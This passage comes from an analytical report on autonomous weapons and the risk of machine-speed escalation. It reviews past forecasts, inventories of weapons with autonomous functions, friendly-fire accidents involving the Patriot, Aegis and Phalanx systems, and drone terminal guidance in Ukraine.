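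*Slaughterbots* gets no credit for the component technologies, because the difficulty lay in combining them. Euromaidan Press' 2026 article *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* drew on interviews with more than a dozen developers, drone makers, analysts and soldiers, several of whom described integration as a bigger obstacle than the AI model. One manufacturer said that matching the ground below to stored images was impressive, but that some 35 other pieces also had to work. Fitting the software into a small drone also adds weight and uses power, which leaves less room for explosives. The phrase "technologies that we already have" made the remaining work sound smaller than it was, though none of this shows that Russell was wrong.

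The Institute for the Study of War's forecast was right but easy, because it covered only a few months and most things that aren't widespread in June still aren't by the end of the year. The experts of 2012 were guessing two or three decades ahead. A developer called "Walrus" in the Euromaidan Press article made a riskier forecast, saying he expected increasing adoption of autonomous drones within 18 months. That period ends in 2027 or early 2028.

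### The 2012 estimate worked through

The expert estimate relayed in *Losing Humanity* is the oldest warning in the table, and its score depends heavily on definitions. "Within 20 to 30 years" of 2012 sets a deadline between 2032 and 2042, so an earlier arrival would also fit the estimate.

Human Rights Watch defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. It included weapons with a human supervisor if the supervision was too limited to make a practical difference. It excluded automatic defensive guns because they carry out pre-programmed actions in a structured setting. It wrote that fully autonomous weapons "do not yet exist".

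The Harpy, an Israeli radar-hunting drone, was about two decades old when Human Rights Watch listed it among precursors in which humans "still retain control" over lethal force. Under the Pentagon's definition, however, the Harpy was already an autonomous weapon, so the experts' forecast would have come true before it was published. The forecast makes sense only if the experts meant a more capable machine, one that can tell targets apart in cluttered surroundings.

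By 2025 there were reports of such machines. The Institute for the Study of War, in the same paper where it called the AI revolution premature, relayed accounts of a Russian swarm drone that detects, classifies and selects targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day in tests. Other reports describe attacks by unsupervised drones in 2024 and 2025. If even one of these accounts is accurate, the technology arrived about 13 years after *Losing Humanity* and about seven years before the start of the predicted range.

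But the accounts may be wrong. The institute's own Russia researcher, Kateryna Stepanenko, told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that automatic decision-making was "still missing". The article concludes that weapons combining navigation, detection, selection and attack in one package don't exist yet, although Walrus said in it that both sides already had the capability and rarely used it. Part of this disagreement is probably about reliability. Another programmer told the reporters that it was extremely difficult to make such systems reliable at scale, which is a higher standard than that of the experts in 2012, who had said only that someone could develop the weapons.

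If the reports are right, the estimate came true early, and the text was too cautious about deployment because it placed even the development of these weapons later than their reported use. If the reports are wrong, the estimate isn't due for at least six more years. Neither result supports the complaint that campaigners raised false alarms about the technology.

*Losing Humanity* mainly warned about dangers other than a flash war, so the absence of one doesn't count against it either. It argued that robots couldn't tell a frightened civilian from a fighter, that it would be unclear whom to punish for unlawful killings, and that leaders would go to war more readily if their own troops weren't at risk.

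### Escalation claims without dates

Nobody has observed escalation at machine speed, but that doesn't settle whether the two escalation claims in the table are right. Both depend on conditions that armed forces have mostly not met, and they use the verbs "permit" and "could". The claims had almost no risk of being proved wrong, so the fact that they haven't been refuted should not count in their favor.

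The doubters made no testable forecast on this question either. The American and British officials wrote about human control, and the Institute for the Study of War wrote about how many AI drones were in use. None of them predicted that opposing autonomous weapons would meet in large numbers before some date without their commanders losing control, though a confident sceptic should be willing to predict this.

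There is more evidence on feasibility, where the two dated warnings have held up at least as well as the official forecasts, some of which were too bold. Besides the swarms, the UK Ministry of Defence expected automatic recognition of difficult objects, such as one person in a crowd or a particular vehicle in a queue of traffic, to become achievable by the end of 2020. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer said that the cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise targets 500 metres away. The comparison is a little unfair, because the ministry had more expensive aircraft in mind.

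Being right about feasibility weakens the argument that the warnings are science fiction. It doesn't make someone a good judge of escalation, because knowing how fast image recognition will improve is different from knowing what two governments will do after their drones have shot at each other.

### Warnings meant to prove false

Both letters about autonomous weapons were attempts to prevent the future they described, and the 2015 letter ends with a call for a ban. Scoring them as ordinary forecasts could therefore count a successful warning as a failed prediction. Similarly, a doctor's warning that smoking will kill a patient isn't refuted if the patient quits and lives to 90.

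It is fair to object that the warnings may have prevented a flash war by changing what states did, but we would want evidence that states changed course and that the warnings were the reason. For autonomous weapons, that evidence is thin. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), 123 states agreed in December 2016 to begin formal talks, and 19 of the participating states had by then called for a ban. The first meeting, due in August 2017, didn't take place because a few states hadn't paid their contributions. There is still no ban, so a treaty can't have prevented a flash war.

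The American and British assurances of human control both date from 2011, before *Losing Humanity*, which makes it harder to argue that the warnings worked indirectly, by making officers reluctant to delegate. British officials did know that some scientists wanted a ban, and cited the International Committee for Robot Arms Control as an example, but their stated reasons for keeping people involved were mostly practical. Testing and certifying the software would be slow and very expensive, and a machine would have difficulty meeting the legal duties to spare civilians and avoid disproportionate harm.

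Evidence from the war in Ukraine points the same way. Euromaidan Press reports that many Ukrainians, and even some Russians, are wary of autonomous weapons, especially because of friendly fire, but that these reservations have done little to slow the race. Developers say full autonomy is still rare because of unreliable recognition and the cost of putting good hardware into a drone that will blow up. None of the sources for these predictions describes a government that, for fear of escalation, refused to field a working weapon its commanders wanted. Such a case would be the strongest evidence that a warning had succeeded.

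Warnings can also help to bring about what they describe. Michael Klare's review of *Army of None* quotes Scharre's observation that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seemed to be "the assumption that others might do so". Scharre worried that this could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. The 2015 letter called for a ban, but a general who read in it that an arms race was "virtually inevitable" once any major power pushed ahead could reasonably have decided to start early. If warnings can both restrain armed forces and spur them on, restraint isn't necessarily the larger effect.

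### The problem of a hand-picked sample

The twelve statements are not a random sample. They are mostly famous ones, and a warning usually becomes famous by being vivid. "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" spread more widely than a careful estimate with error bars would have. An official who dismissed the subject in 2013 probably left no quotation, so the doubters in the table may be more thoughtful than doubters in general.

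Totals are also easy to manipulate by choosing which statements to count. Seven of the twelve statements can't be tested. Listing the 2015 letter's claims about an arms race and the black market separately would make that nine of fourteen. Someone could embarrass officials by adding more dates from old technology roadmaps, or embarrass campaigners by collecting every remark about time running out. Russell, for example, said in 2017 that the window to act was "closing fast", and diplomats are still negotiating nine years later.

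A better test would choose the source of the forecasts before anyone looked at the results. Researchers could take every forecast in the records of the UN talks from, say, 2014 to 2018, remove the speakers' names, and have two people score each one separately. Until someone does this, percentages from a table like this one mean very little.

The lack of dates on the escalation claims is easier to check, because a single counterexample would be informative. If a prominent campaigner said before 2020 that autonomous weapons would start a war by 2025, that prediction failed, and sceptics would be entitled to use it.

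## What inventories of weapons show

Several groups have tried to list the weapons that already have autonomous functions. Their totals range from ten to 381, mainly because they count different things. Conn (2025) calls autonomous capabilities ubiquitous in modern weapons, but these capabilities include navigation and obstacle avoidance. A list of every weapon with one would cover much of a modern arsenal and be of little use for assessing flash war. The useful numbers are how many weapons can select and attack a target by themselves, and how many of those go out to search for one.

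### The counts of 2016 and 2017

Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University and Oxford, compiled one of the early large datasets of weapons in 2016. Roff and Moyes (2017), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, describe it as covering weapons deployed by the five largest arms exporters (the United States, Russia, China, Germany and France), with 256 systems so far. *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems and meaningful human control*, a web page from Article 36, the organisation Moyes directs, describes the database as also covering weapons in development, so some of the 256 may not have been in service.

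Roff coded each automated function separately. Popular Science's *Autonomous Weapons Are Already Here* gives the homing missile as an example. A person directs a homing missile by choosing its target, so 256 isn't a count of autonomous weapons. Roff also complained to the Future of Life Institute, which helped fund the research, that the Pentagon's definition doesn't make clear whether "select" means more than "detect". If detecting is enough, a homing missile that finds its assigned target with its own sensor counts as autonomous, and the number of autonomous weapons multiplies.

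*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by Boulanin and Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 381 systems as of April 2017. Each has at least one autonomous function in movement, targeting, intelligence, cooperation with other machines or soldiers, or monitoring of its own condition. The study concentrates on 12 large arms-producing countries. It includes 195 unarmed systems, such as surveillance drones, partly because armed forces could put weapons on them later. It leaves out missiles, torpedoes and other guided munitions, which would have needed a separate study, and refers readers to Roff's dataset for those. SIPRI's total and Roff's therefore cover partly different machines and can't be compared to measure growth.

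SIPRI recorded 225 of its systems as fully developed, 131 as in development and 11 as cancelled. It had no information on the status of the other 14. Much of the data came from company websites, press releases, news articles and YouTube videos. The researchers tried to find three independent sources for each system but had trouble doing so for many. They used colours to grade the reliability of the entries.

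### Forty-nine weapons that can attack by themselves

SIPRI found some autonomy in targeting in 154 of the 381 systems. In 50 of these, software helps a person find or follow a target, and the person decides whether to fire. Another 24 are surveillance systems, and all but one are known to be unarmed. For 31 more, mostly air defence systems, SIPRI couldn't establish whether they can fire without approval. The remaining 49 can attack without an operator's direct involvement. The appendix lists weapons with "autonomous engagement" by type, and they also total 49.

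| Type | Number | Purpose | Status in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence guns and missiles | 19 | Defence | 18 developed, 1 in development |
| Active protection systems for armoured vehicles | 17 | Defence | 7 in use, 3 in development, 6 never acquired, 1 retired |
| Sentry guns | 3 | Defence | 2 in use, 1 retired |
| Loitering munitions | 9 | Attack | 4 operational, 5 cancelled |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | 1 | Attack | In development |

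Of the 49 weapons, 39 were defensive and ten were built for attack. Only four of those ten were operational, all of them Israeli: the Harpy, its successors the Harop and the Harpy NG, and the Orbiter 1K. This provides little basis for a flash war, because two purely defensive weapons facing each other will mostly remain idle.

The United States, Germany and Britain had worked on the five loitering munitions that never entered service. SIPRI attributes most of these cancellations to technical problems, cost, and controversy over letting a weapon choose its own targets. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it couldn't control at all times. This is decent evidence for the sceptics' view that armed forces hold back from delegating targeting decisions to weapons. But it isn't evidence that the campaigners' warnings worked, because at least four of the five programmes had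 ended by 2011, the year before Human Rights Watch called for a ban.

The figure of 49 probably includes two sentry guns that don't belong in the table. SIPRI's own text says that the South Korean SGR-A1 and the Israeli Sentry Tech, two of the three sentry guns listed, can reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes over. The 17 active protection systems do belong in the table, but it's hard to call them supervised, because the crew can switch the system off but can't react in time to stop a particular shot.

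Leaving out guided munitions also removed some relevant weapons. Operators of Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can assign it an area and a type of target, such as armoured vehicles, and the missile then finds targets of that type there. SIPRI called it the only operational munition that selects targets in this way, though the appendix lists a Norwegian anti-ship missile that has the same ability and three users.

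### Harpy

The Harpy is the oldest of the four attacking weapons. SIPRI dates it to 1994 or earlier. Israel developed it after the 1982 war in Lebanon, in which Israeli forces used radar-homing missiles and decoy drones together to suppress air defences.

Before launching the original Harpy, operators program the area in which it may attack. The drone flies there, switches on a seeker that picks up radar emissions, and can circle for about two hours. When it finds a radar that fits its instructions, it dives into the radar without anyone approving the target. The Harop and the Harpy NG also have a mode that keeps a person in control, but the original Harpy always operates without human control once launched.

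SIPRI counted six users without naming them. Other accounts usually list Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as buyers, besides Israel itself.

The Harpy chooses its own targets and has been on sale for three decades, yet it has caused less outcry than might be expected. One likely reason is that it works much like the anti-radar missiles armed forces already had, except that it can wait for a radar to switch on. Another is that people don't emit radar signals, so they don't picture the Harpy hunting them. SIPRI expected most governments and independent experts to find most existing autonomous systems unproblematic as currently used. But it also notes that existing systems can't detect whether civilians are near a target.

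These reasons concern harm to civilians, and they don't settle whether the Harpy could contribute to a flash war. The Harpy targets the radars of air defence systems, the largest group in the table. If an air defence battery in automatic mode fires at an approaching Harpy, two opposing autonomous weapons are fighting each other. The exchange would probably end there, unless the battery also fired at the launcher. Still, both kinds of weapon have been available since the 1990s.

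### "At least 30 countries"

Writers often say that at least 30 countries have human-supervised defensive weapons. The figure comes from work by Scharre and Horowitz at CNAS around 2015, and is based on which countries had particular guns and missile systems. This minimum was already low by 2017, because SIPRI credited a single Swiss anti-aircraft gun, the Skyguard GDF-005, with 35 users. It credited the American Phalanx with 22 and the Russian AK-630 with 19.

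SIPRI's own total was much higher: it found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. But the accompanying map includes "semi-automatic" systems, and for many air defence systems SIPRI couldn't tell whether they can fire without approval. If its entries are right, probably between 35 and 89 countries had weapons that could do so in 2017. "At least 30" is therefore still true but not very informative. It also doesn't show how many of these countries ever switch on the automatic mode, which matters more for these weapons' record of accidents and interceptions.

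### What later lists add

The 2017 totals are out of date. Target recognition software in fielded weapons then relied on stored profiles, and machine learning was used only in experiments. Russian and Ukrainian developers have since begun fitting image-recognition models to small drones. SIPRI's table of autonomous loitering munitions also does not include the Turkish Kargu-2, the subject of the disputed report from Libya.

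Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts have published studies of how automation changes the operator's role in air defence systems and loitering munitions. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) presents ten weapons and was produced by Automated Decision Research, the Stop Killer Robots research project that also runs a weapons database. The report describes older weapons as mostly defensive, often fixed in place beside their operators and limited to set types of target. Newer weapons can cover a larger area for longer, may have more complicated target profiles, and come from a larger and more varied group of makers. The campaign chose the ten examples to show that variety, so they can't show what proportion of weapons has changed.

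The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) describes another database, Autonomous Weapons Watch, which covers autonomous weapons that companies are developing and selling. Its scope is wider than Roff's, because a weapon can be on sale without any armed force having deployed it. The guide names as manufacturers Anduril (United States), Norinco (China), STM (Turkey), Elbit Systems (Israel) and the Kalashnikov Group (Russia). Some of the apparent change since 2017, when all four operational attacking weapons were Israeli, is real, but a manufacturer's name doesn't reveal what the weapon is for. Norinco, for example, was already in SIPRI's table as the maker of a defensive gun. The guide acknowledges that independently verified accounts of autonomous weapons in recent conflicts are limited.

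### Brochures and settings

All these lists mainly record what a weapon can do, often according to the company that sells it, so they can miss how it is used. The Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, counts as one of the 49 autonomous weapons. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to warn intruders and shoot them without human help. Prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a mode in which an operator has to enter a password and then give the order to fire. According to DODAAM, every customer had chosen that mode.

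The same thing happened in combat in April 2016, when Azerbaijan used the Harop against six Armenian targets in Nagorno-Karabakh, including air defence systems, artillery and a bus full of volunteers. The Harop can find and attack targets alone, but Azerbaijani forces reportedly kept a person in control. If we had relied on an inventory, we would have counted these strikes as contact between an autonomous weapon and enemy air defences, even though they added nothing to exposure.

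A weapon's setting can also change during a single voyage. Klare's review of *Army of None* describes an "auto-special" mode on American warships with the Aegis combat system, in which the system launches missiles by itself unless someone aborts the strike. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. A database entry can record that this mode exists, but not how many hours a year a ship spends in it, which a measure based on use would need.

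Munro and Hehir (2026), in *Welcome back to The Autonomous Weapons Newsletter!*, go further and argue that outsiders can't fully know how much autonomy an attack involved unless the armed force that carried it out confirms it, even if the manufacturer has described the weapon as autonomous. They suggest some clues to autonomy, such as a very high number of strikes, the use of swarms, or an attack that continues without a stable data link or satellite positioning. These clues are weaker than Munro and Hehir suggest. A drone that keeps attacking after its link drops may be following a target that a person marked, as early versions of the Switchblade 600 could. A high rate of strikes may mean only that software is proposing targets to people faster.

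## The service record of supervised defensive systems

The American systems Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis have the best-known accidents of any supervised defensive systems. Phalanx entered service around 1980, and the other two followed within a few years. In routine use, these systems are the closest armed forces have come to fighting at machine speed, because a crew under missile attack may have only seconds to respond.

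### How one engagement runs

Phalanx is a rotary cannon with its own radars that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. A search radar detects an object, and a computer checks whether it is approaching, whether its speed fits a missile's and whether it could still turn to hit the ship. None of these checks distinguishes a friendly aircraft from an enemy one. In manual mode, the console displays a recommendation to fire and a sailor presses a button. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire by itself at a range of about 1.5 kilometres, and the radar tracks both the target and the shells so that the computer can correct the aim.

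A ship's crew controls Phalanx mainly through the earlier decision to switch on its automatic mode. A sailor watching the console can still order the gun to hold fire, but a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers 1.5 kilometres in about five seconds, and nobody can recall shells once the gun has fired them.

Patriot defends an area on land against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar detects and identifies targets and passes the information to a computerised control station, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. The computer classifies each object by its position, speed, electronic emissions and response to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. The operators watch symbols on a screen in a trailer. In the semi-automatic mode, the computer ranks the threats and a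 person orders each launch. In the automatic mode, the computer launches unless a person intervenes. The missile flies towards a calculated meeting point, receives corrections by radio and finds the target with its own radar at the end. According to *Army of None*, the crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Months before a deployment, the ship's officers start writing rules for how Aegis should treat each kind of threat. They might keep a person in charge of firing at aircraft but allow automatic fire against cruise missiles, which give less warning. When the ship arrives, the crew tests the rules with the weapons disconnected to check whether anything in the local traffic would trigger them. Only the captain can activate the rules, unless he has delegated that power in writing.

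Scharre watched a crew demonstrate the four settings in a simulator, under a captain named Galluch.

| Aegis setting | What the computer does | What a person does | Time to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the target | Prepares the shot and fires | Under a minute |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Finishes preparing it and fires | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Fires | Not stated |
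| Auto-Special | Prepares the shot and fires | Can stop it | A few seconds |

Even in Auto-Special, nothing could fire until an officer turned a key that connected power to the weapons. He turned it just before the shot and back as soon as the missile had gone. In one run, the crew also destroyed a missile in flight by pressing a button. This is much tighter supervision than the mode's name suggests, but the crew faced one simulated target at a time. Galluch told Scharre that the watch is only ten or twelve people and that the automatic setting is for attacks that would overwhelm them. In such an attack, the key would presumably stay on, and nobody would have time to consider each shot.

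*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the US Army and Navy ran their similar systems, Patriot and Aegis, in opposite ways. Both approaches have killed people by mistake. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, whereas the Navy trained several sailors to identify each radar contact, a task they can do by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

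### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order to fire. His ship was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when the airliner took off from an airport that fighters also used. An Iranian F-14 took off at nearly the same time, and the crew confused the two. They reported a military aircraft descending towards them, although the airliner was climbing along its normal route and answering IFF queries as a civilian aircraft.

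CSET cites analysis concluding that Aegis worked correctly and the crew misread it, but *Machine Failing* (2024) counts the shootdown among accidents to which flawed software development contributed. Both accounts can be right, because the data were correct but the display made them easy to misread in the middle of a battle. The consoles showed altitude as a number without its trend, so a sailor had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

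Scharre thinks more automation might have saved the airliner, because Aegis shouldn't have fired at it if its rules were well written. That is plausible, but it assumes that the officers who wrote the rules had considered civilian flights from a shared airport. Crews have made similar mistakes with other air defences. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of how automation has changed the operator's role, also examines Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which Iranian forces shot down in 2020. The two attacks killed 474 people.

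### Phalanx accidents

Phalanx has killed far fewer people. In a 1989 exercise, the gun on USS El Paso hit a target drone and then fired again at the falling wreckage. Some of the rounds hit USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. The usual accounts don't give the control mode, though firing again at wreckage suggests the gun was operating automatically.

During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, metal strips that confuse a missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was reportedly in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

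In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for it. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators blamed an officer who gave the order to fire before the aircraft was clear, so a human decision contributed here too.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. The control mode was different in each incident.

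The crew that shot down the Tornado saw what appeared to be an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming towards their own radar. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reported that they had 60 seconds to decide whether to fire. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operator training.

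The second battery was in manual mode for anti-radiation missiles and in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Its screen showed an approaching ballistic missile that did not exist. The false track probably came from interference between the battery's radar and another Patriot radar nearby. The commander ordered the launchers from "standby" to "operate". That was the last human decision, because the computer fired two missiles as soon as the launchers were ready. The missiles flew to where the false track indicated a target should be, searched for one and found Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18. His IFF was working and the radar had classified his jet as an aircraft, but the computer had fired at the false track.

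The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, eight successfully and the ninth probably so. But those missiles arrived among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft, a ratio the board rounded to 4,000 friendly aircraft per enemy missile. The board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

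If the software mistook an aircraft for a missile on only one flight in 10,000, it would still produce about four false alarms in 41,000 flights, alongside nine real missiles. An operator who believed every alarm would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

The accident rate depends on the denominator. Breaking Defense counts two shootdowns in 11 Patriot launches, or 18 per cent. *Army of None* arrives at 25 per cent by adding a third incident in which an American F-16 fired at a Patriot battery, although that wasn't a Patriot launch. Per coalition flight, the rate was about one in 20,000. The 18 per cent figure is more useful to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm, and the per-flight figure to a pilot deciding whether to fly.

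The board also blamed the IFF equipment, which had performed badly in many training exercises, and poor communications that could leave a battery "very much alone". It recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

### Why operators believed the display

Army investigators found that Patriot crews had a culture of "trusting the system without question". Researchers call this uncritical trust *automation bias*. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, drew on more than 35 years of work with Patriot and similar systems as an Army engineering psychologist. Breaking Defense quotes his conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Patriot crew in the Tornado shootdown officially had a human-directed weapon, but if the lieutenant would have approved whatever the screen showed, the software had in practice selected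 the target.

Bias only partly explains these accidents. Scharre says the operators in the F/A-18 case couldn't have known that the missile their system reported wasn't real. If it had been real and they had hesitated, it might have killed the troops they were protecting. A sceptical operator needs another source of information to check against, and these crews had little. The Vincennes crew, by contrast, had correct information from Aegis but didn't believe or notice it. Telling operators to trust the machine less would have helped in the F/A-18 case but done harm on the Vincennes.

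Training probably matters more than the choice of mode. Hawley told Scharre that Aegis crews learn from using their system every day at sea, while Patriot crews practised in a "sham environment" that was too easy. The Army also rated Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, which discouraged them from setting tests that crews might fail. Scharre wrote in 2018 that Aegis ships had gone nearly 30 years without another incident like the Vincennes.

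### Friendly fire from 2024 to 2026

That run ended in the Red Sea in the early hours of 22 December 2024, although nobody died this time. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after a Houthi attack on the group. One missile destroyed a jet after both crew members had ejected, and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but didn't fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

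The crew thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and mistook the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile. The IFF system was faulty, and the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch didn't know the IFF wasn't working. Crew members told investigators that it had failed often, but according to Air Force Times the investigation found an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and the data link were working. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, and officials said the IFF problem wasn't limited to cruisers.

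Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the battle watch did not order a hold or cease fire until almost five minutes after the first report. The two launches came about a minute apart, so a prompt order might have spared the second crew their near miss.

The published accounts don't give the Aegis control mode. The investigation called the captain's "decision to shoot" wrong, which suggests that he, not Auto-Special, initiated the launches. The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), emphasises too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that subordinates didn't challenge a mistaken decision firmly enough.

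The loss of a Ukrainian F-16 in August 2024 is weaker evidence. The aircraft crashed during a Russian bombardment, and a Ukrainian member of parliament blamed a Patriot. The cause was still under investigation when *Ukrainian president fires air force commander after fatal F-16 crash* (Novikov and Arhirova, 2024) reported that American experts had joined the inquiry.

In March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which suggests a missile battery. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* later reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that suspicion had fallen on at least one Kuwaiti fighter. If that is right, a pilot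 probably made the mistake, and the case doesn't belong in the record of automated defences.

### No runaway exchange

None of these accidents led to a runaway exchange, and there is no documented case of one involving Phalanx, Patriot or Aegis.

The closest cases to a flash war happened among American forces in 2003. In one, two Patriot radars probably interfered with each other in a way nobody had foreseen, and a battery fired at the false target this produced. The batteries stood in an unusual line along the road to Baghdad, which may have made their radars overlap. This gives some support to the claim that automated systems can interact unpredictably, since these were two copies of the same system, which one army owned and could test together. In the other case, an F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, reportedly because its radar had locked on to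 the jet. A machine's behaviour provoked this attack, but a person decided to make it and the battery didn't fire back.

The Missouri also carried Phalanx guns in 1991, but they didn't return the Jarrett's fire because the Phalanx of that period fired at incoming missiles and aircraft, not at the ship that had launched them. Patriot and Aegis have longer range, but in air defence they too shoot at objects in a bounded space around what they protect and don't attack the opponent's territory. When they destroy a missile, the opponent loses a weapon it had already fired, and its remaining weapons have no new attack to detect.

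Heavy use of these systems therefore adds very little experience of autonomous weapons facing each other. By the time of the Gettysburg accident, Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times, and officials said over 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. Even if every ship had used Auto-Special throughout, people had launched the Houthi missiles and drones, and no Houthi software was set to retaliate when Aegis shot one down.

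If a defensive system kills people on the other side, their government still has to choose a response. The Vincennes killed 290 people, and many Iranians believed the attack was deliberate, but Iran had days to consider what to do. Within weeks it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

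## Reports from the front in Ukraine: piloted drones and terminal guidance

In Ukraine, both armies have let software fly the last part of a drone's attack, mainly because the radio link tends to fail just before the drone reaches its target. Phalanx crews, by contrast, use automatic mode because of speed.

The most common attack drone of the war is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera. Jammers drown out the video and the pilot's commands with radio noise. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers, describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of about 200–300 metres around valuable equipment. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, and Ukrainian ones frequently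 interfere with Ukrainian drones too. Hills or buildings can also block the signal.

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served with a Ukrainian FPV team for six months in 2024 and 2025. According to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026), he arrived excited and left "a bit disillusioned". He described standard FPV drones as highly susceptible to jamming.

A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses 300 metres in about 11 seconds, so even simple software can help a lot if it keeps the drone pointed at one object for that long. The software also avoids the delay in the radio link, which can reach two or three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at where it appears on the screen will probably miss.

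### From lock-on to impact

CSIS describes attacks with two Ukrainian guidance systems, the widely used VGI-9 and a module from a company called The Fourth Law. The two systems work in roughly the same way.

1. The pilot takes off and flies towards the target area by video. The VGI-9 shows the strength of the signal, and if jamming sets in early, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction until the drone has passed through.
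2. The pilot finds a target on the screen and locks on to it, in The Fourth Law's system by flipping a single switch.
3. One program, the tracker, follows the target's shape or contrast from one video frame to the next. Another steers the drone towards it.
4. The drone enters the jammed zone and the link drops. If the link holds, the pilot can still nudge the VGI-9 towards a weak spot, such as thinner armour.
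5. The drone completes the dive and explodes.

A drone with terminal guidance is a human-directed weapon because a person has chosen the target. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't call the drone off, but the same is true of an artillery shell after firing. Two armies could launch any number of these drones at each other without adding to exposure, because each drone would attack only after a pilot had chosen its target.

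The tracker may fail to distinguish the target from other objects. The Institute for the Study of War reported that video from January 2024 showed a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, locking on to an armoured vehicle and then swerving at the last moment into a pile of debris. Such a malfunction can endanger people nearby because the drone hits something nobody chose, but it doesn't make the Lancet an autonomous weapon.

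### Fibre-optic cable as an alternative

Some FPV drones unwind a fibre-optic cable behind them as they fly. The cable carries the video and the commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and the pilot keeps control until impact. Wire-guided weapons are decades old, but Russian forces began to cause serious trouble with fibre-optic drones in mid-2024, and a year later Ukraine was racing to catch up. A long cable adds weight, which reduces the explosives the drone can carry and shortens the flight.

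According to the Institute for the Study of War, both armies turned to fibre-optic drones after running into difficulties with drones that recognise images. The delegation claim rests on competition in speed, but here the pressure came from jamming, and both armies were willing to keep a pilot where a cable could get around it. They chose the cable because it worked better at the time, so their choice doesn't show reluctance to delegate.

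Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, says in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that Ukraine will lose if Russia lets machines decide in microseconds while Ukrainians take minutes or hours. But terminal guidance doesn't shorten that decision, because a pilot still has to find a target and mark it.

### Where the hit rates come from

CSIS reported that guidance raises the share of attacks that succeed from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed that these figures were correct, but the figures don't come from a trial, and some of those companies presumably sell guidance systems.

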